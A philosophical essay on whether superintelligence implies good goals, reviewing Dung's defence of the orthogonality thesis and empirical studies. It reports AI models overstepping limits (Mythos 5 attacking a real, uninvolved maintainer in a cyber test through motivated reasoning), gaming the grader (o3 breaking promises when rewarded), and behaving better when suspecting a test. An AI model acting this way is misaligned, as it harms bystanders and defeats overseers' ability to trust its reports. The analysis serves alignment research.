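Dung's main reply to Railton, and to Müller and Cannon, is that the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever and still care only about paperclips. This answers the argument that an intelligent agent must be good at moral reasoning. It is less effective against Railton, who defines ethical sensitivity as the ability to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. He also describes artificial systems that give intrinsic weight to other agents' goals when choosing what to do. His hypothesis is therefore partly about motivation, and Dung would need to show that the motivational part can be separated from general learning.

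### Internalism and the amoralist

Dung also considers an argument from moral realism and internalism that he credits to an earlier paper by Häggström. If there are knowable moral truths, the argument goes, a superintelligence would know them. If sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, it would also be motivated to act on those truths.

These premises have respectable support. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Moral internalism had the support of 41.18%, slightly less than the 44.80% for externalism, which denies that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably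 lower.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A superintelligence might not be normal or rational in this sense, or its desire for paperclips might outweigh its moral motivation. Dung still grants the stronger view for the sake of argument.

His reply concerns amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to follow it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but has no desire to act on it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that her statements about what she ought to do don't express genuine moral judgements. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply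 only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, and would not rule out the killing.

This reply has a drawback that Dung doesn't discuss. If the AI makes no genuine moral judgements, it is hard to see how it could have genuine moral knowledge. Dung must therefore reject the premise that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, at least in the internalist's sense. Müller and Cannon could object that an agent without this knowledge lacks part of general intelligence. But such an agent could still have every ability it needs to predict, persuade and defeat humans, and those abilities are what make it dangerous.

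### Does Dung refute Müller and Cannon?

Dung agrees with much of Müller and Cannon's diagnosis. He says that the orthogonality thesis assumes an instrumental understanding of intelligence, and he accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals. But he argues that it might have no motive to change them. Müller and Cannon had considered a similar repair, in which an AI has moral insight without moral motivation.

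They thought this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But Dung reads the thesis as a claim about which final goals an intelligent agent can have, so he counts an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation as an example of orthogonality. His version of the argument avoids the problem they identified, though it doesn't refute their claim that the original uses "intelligence" in two senses. To answer Dung, they would have to show that moral insight changes what an agent wants.

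Their best evidence is that humans revise their goals. Dung offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might not. The first is that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is unconvincing because people also seem to value their children and their honesty for their own sake. And a hunger striker refuses food for a cause while still feeling hungry. So if drives are our only final goals, then final goals don't determine what we do, and a drive to make paperclips might not determine what an AI does either.

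Dung's second explanation is that humans and AI systems may differ, because training gives an AI its final goals independently of its intelligence. This is more promising because it doesn't require a doubtful theory of human motives, but it depends on how AI systems get their goals.

### Where an AI's goals come from

Dung argues that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, if rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have become highly skilled at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. If the reward function determines a system's final goal, skill and final goals are independent, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

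But the reward function doesn't always determine a system's goal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that engineers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also developed the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The example doesn't help Müller and Cannon much, because the agent acquired this goal through training and not by reflecting on what was worth doing.

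Dung also leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could come from any reward function, as skill at a video game can. If only certain kinds of training could produce those abilities, intelligence would limit an AI's goals indirectly.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that there is such a limit. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. An organism uses its values to judge what is relevant, and without them it would face the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, far too many to examine. Heylighen thinks that an AI with a single goal would face the same problem in the real world, where the possibilities are unlimited.

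He argues that large language models avoid this because they learn from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. They absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent can't consider everything, but it need not use ethics to decide what is relevant. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human without examining every sequence of moves, and its training rewarded only the result of the game. Heylighen also says that language models need guardrails (training that makes them refuse harmful requests) and that users can sometimes get around them. If a model can still help competently with a harmful plan when its guardrails fail, its knowledge doesn't depend on its good values. He also thinks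 that these models' preferences are all acquired and that their goals come from users. If so, they would behave well because they had learned human preferences, rather than because they had judged a goal of their own to be wrong.

Thorstad argues more narrowly that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality and instructions so poorly that people would have to give it crude goals. In Russell's example of such a goal, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would infect all humans to speed up its research. It refused, saying its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

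One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had the power, and Dung's amoralist could give the same answer. But Thorstad's point about design doesn't assume that moral understanding alone motivates a system. If a system understands what people mean, designers can try to train it to do what they mean instead of maximising a simple score. This makes a paperclip maximiser less likely, but whether it works depends on whether the training gives the system the intended motive.

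### Müller's 2026 summary of the dispute

Müller covers the dispute in one sentence of his 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He says he and Cannon argued that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together imply two incompatible notions of intelligence, one with moral cognition and one without. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. Müller adds that others have supported orthogonality, cites Dung for the opposing view, and doesn't say which side is right.

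In the 2021 paper, the conflict was between orthogonality and the singularity claim. The summary instead emphasizes an AI that can work out that it needs electricity or money but never questions its goal. By describing the two notions as intelligence with and without moral cognition, the summary also leaves out the case that Dung defends, an AI that has moral cognition and is not moved by it.

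## Whether language models act on the moral reasons they state

Dung's amoralist is a hypothetical superintelligence that understands morality but isn't moved by it. Current language models already answer moral questions, and as agents they carry out long tasks with little supervision, so researchers can compare what a model says about an act with what it does. If the two differ, the model may be a modest kind of amoralist, or it may not make judgements or act for reasons at all.

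### What acting for reasons requires

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are genuine agents. Their example of basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They argue that an AI system only optimises objectives its designers chose. Full autonomy, in their view, requires more, including having one's own values and the skill to examine and revise them. They compare current systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, and add that the systems cannot critically revise what they acquired in training.

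But the bacterium did not choose its goal either, so the remaining argument is that language models lack critical reflection. Here Formosa and colleagues assume that language models respond mechanically to prompts. That description fits less well when a model works on a security test for more than a hundred turns and changes its plan whenever something fails, although an agent can change its plan without questioning its goal.

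Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning and acting for reasons. Dung describes ChatGPT as lacking even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because it does nothing until prompted and can only produce text. A model that can run programs and use the internet has more efficacy, and one that pursues a task for hours is probably better at planning, but neither ability shows that a model acts for reasons.

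On Dung's demanding standard, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can adjust to new evidence, and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or reject them. Dung does not require consciousness, and he leaves open whether a system could act for reasons while meeting only a weaker standard. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that some reinforcement learning systems already meet a simpler standard, because they predict the results of their actions and so represent facts that count in favour of those actions, given their goals. Dung treats this as a form of goal-directedness.

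In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a fully responsible moral agent must be able to act intentionally, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, but need not be conscious. In her view, existing systems have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and their moral competence is minimal. She also thinks it is wrong to hand moral decisions to them, even if their outputs are accurate, because mere behaviour then replaces what should have been a moral action.

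Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes conforming to norms from having a morality of one's own, which requires an agent to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them when they conflict. Lu compares the chess computer Deep Blue, whose success observers attributed to human-designed rules and massive calculation, with AlphaGo, whose new strategies professional players began to study. A machine with its own morality would similarly reach principles that its designers had not supplied. Lu thinks current language models fall short because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next piece of text. This objection is hard to reconcile with Lu's criteria, which concern what a system can do, not how it does it.

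Experiments on behaviour can test part of what Semler requires, though they can't settle whether a model has mental states. If a system responds to moral reasons, changing a morally important fact should change what it does, and changing an irrelevant one should not. In such experiments, a model's "judgement" means only the verdict it gives when asked.

### Good answers to moral questions

For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, novels and other works when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People judged 264 of the answers, covering 51 questions, and their consensus served as the standard. The researchers also tested whether a "constitution", a list of rules in the model's prompt, would improve its choices, and whether an adversarial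 prompt would make them worse.

| Source of the decisions | Agreement with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Robots and AIs in the original works | 21.2% |
| Model alone | 79.4% |
| Model with a constitution | 95.8% |
| Model alone, adversarial prompt | 23.3% |
| Model with a constitution, adversarial prompt | 92.3% |

One question, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, described a paperclip-making AI that could convert all atoms, including those in humans, into paperclips. Google's Gemini, when given a constitution, rejected this plan. It approved of the AI stopping to ask its creators for guidance and of the AI questioning its core programming.

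Such answers don't reveal a model's own final goals, so they don't count against the orthogonality thesis, even though a capable model rejected the paperclip maximiser's goal. Gemini was choosing among answers about an imaginary machine, and an amoralist could have chosen the same ones, as with GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer. People also agreed on the answers to the questions, so Gemini's choices are little evidence of how a model would reason where people disagree.

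The adversarial prompt is more revealing than the high scores. It cut the model's agreement with people from 79.4% to 23.3%, although it had no bearing on whether a machine should launch nuclear missiles or turn people into paperclips. The same model could therefore give mostly good or mostly bad verdicts depending on its instructions. This doesn't show that its final goal changed, because it may have been following instructions throughout. The benchmark shows that a model can reproduce human moral verdicts, and that these verdicts can depend on something other than the merits of the case.

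People may read too much into a model's abilities. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants, which found that people infer moral competence and even moral motivation from an AI's intelligence. For example, participants rated an AI as more moral after reading that a breakthrough had made it more intelligent. The studies did not test AI systems themselves. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to safety training.

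### When a model's answers and actions differ

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It also had access to the real internet, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

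Mythos 5 had described its targets as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, its failure was a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by replaying the episode in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to sixteen clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

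Mythos 5's answers changed with the evidence, and after about four clarifications on average, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its conduct stayed the same, and with all sixteen clarifications it continued to prepare for or attempt an attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and the attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. The ban usually stopped the model, although the fact that a bystander would suffer had not. A person who behaved like this would be obeying an order without caring much about the reason for it. The comparison is imperfect because the ban also removed any doubt about what the task permitted. The three remaining attacks also show that the model did not reliably obey even the ban.

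Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

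### Rival explanations of the gap

The models may have judged the attack to be harmful only because someone asked. The simplest explanation, that they were amoralists who judged it harmful and did not care, assumes that they had already made that judgement while working. Among the runs in which a model attacked, the share with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model apparently never considered harm to bystanders.

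Müller and Cannon thought it arbitrary to suppose that a system could widen its frame enough to find new means but not enough to question what it was doing. Mythos 5 came close to doing this. It looked beyond the simulated network for ways to complete its task, often without considering whom it might harm. Its case shows that a capable system can behave this way, though not that a more intelligent one would.

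In other runs the model did consider harm but found reasons to disregard it, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. They listed fifteen bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Less capable Anthropic models made these mistakes less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

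If this is right, the fault lies partly in the model's judgment, because the goal of finishing the task distorted its view of the facts and therefore its moral verdict. An amoralist doesn't need such arguments, since it can admit that the victim is real and go ahead anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributed the behavior to both motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

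The model may also have had no single judgement to act on or ignore. Developers train models both to answer questions well and to complete long tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to completing long tasks. If so, the model would have learned to say the right thing in conversation without learning to use the same considerations in its work. The researchers could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

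The model's written reasoning may also misrepresent what produced its actions. In the replay, unlike the original incident, the maintainer really was simulated, so any suspicion of this was correct, even if the model's arguments for it were bad. The replay is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5's conduct did not depend on the moral fact that its answers tracked, but much weaker evidence about why.

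### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 other simulated security challenges, each with a defined target. They recorded how often a model attempted to complete an attack on someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
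|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harm or scope |

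Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted to complete an attack, so they conformed equally well. But GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, which suggests that it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. This is still ambiguous evidence of moral motivation, because a model can respect the limits of a task without caring about the people outside it.

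Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, which counts against the idea that greater ability must widen the gap between what models say and what they do. However, the newer models also suspected more often that the researchers were testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is like a shopkeeper who returns the change because he fears the camera. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from this suspicion.

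OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older ones, but this trend is also hard to interpret because models may suspect that the scenario isn't real. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. A model may look worse than it is if it knows the environment is simulated, or better if it recognises that its alignment is being tested.

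### Separating the grader's wishes from the developer's

Researchers can find out whether a model behaves well for the sake of approval only by separating approval from good behaviour. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that aims to do what they want behaves the same as one that aims only for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call the second kind of model a reward-seeker, and they distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

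The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. They trained one copy to believe that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. Both copies then faced the same choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt, or recognise it as a test.

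| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The promise was the same in both conditions, so a model that cared about keeping it should have behaved similarly in both. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise 91% of the time, and anyone who saw only those runs would probably have called it trustworthy.

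Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions simply absorb more from the documents, whomever they describe. They used documents in which different authorities disagreed about trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the disagreement was between two other authorities, the effect changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the models more responsive to the grader in particular.

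This design tests motivation more directly than the AISI replay, in which conduct did not follow changes to the facts about the victim. Here, the experiment changed models' beliefs about approval, and their conduct changed accordingly. But it does not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other final goal, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Their o3 versions also had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the models people use.

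The results complicate Dung's argument that reinforcement learning can give a system almost any goal. Developers who reward honesty may instead get a system that seeks reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that this outcome becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse. One reason may be that keeping promises helps in some tasks and hurts in others, but working out what the grader wants helps in nearly all of them.

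Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), traits became more common if they correlated with higher reward and rarer if they correlated with lower reward. Motivated reasoning could spread this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. A model with this habit could sincerely report that a harmful action was harmless, and a monitor that relied on its stated reasons would miss the harm.
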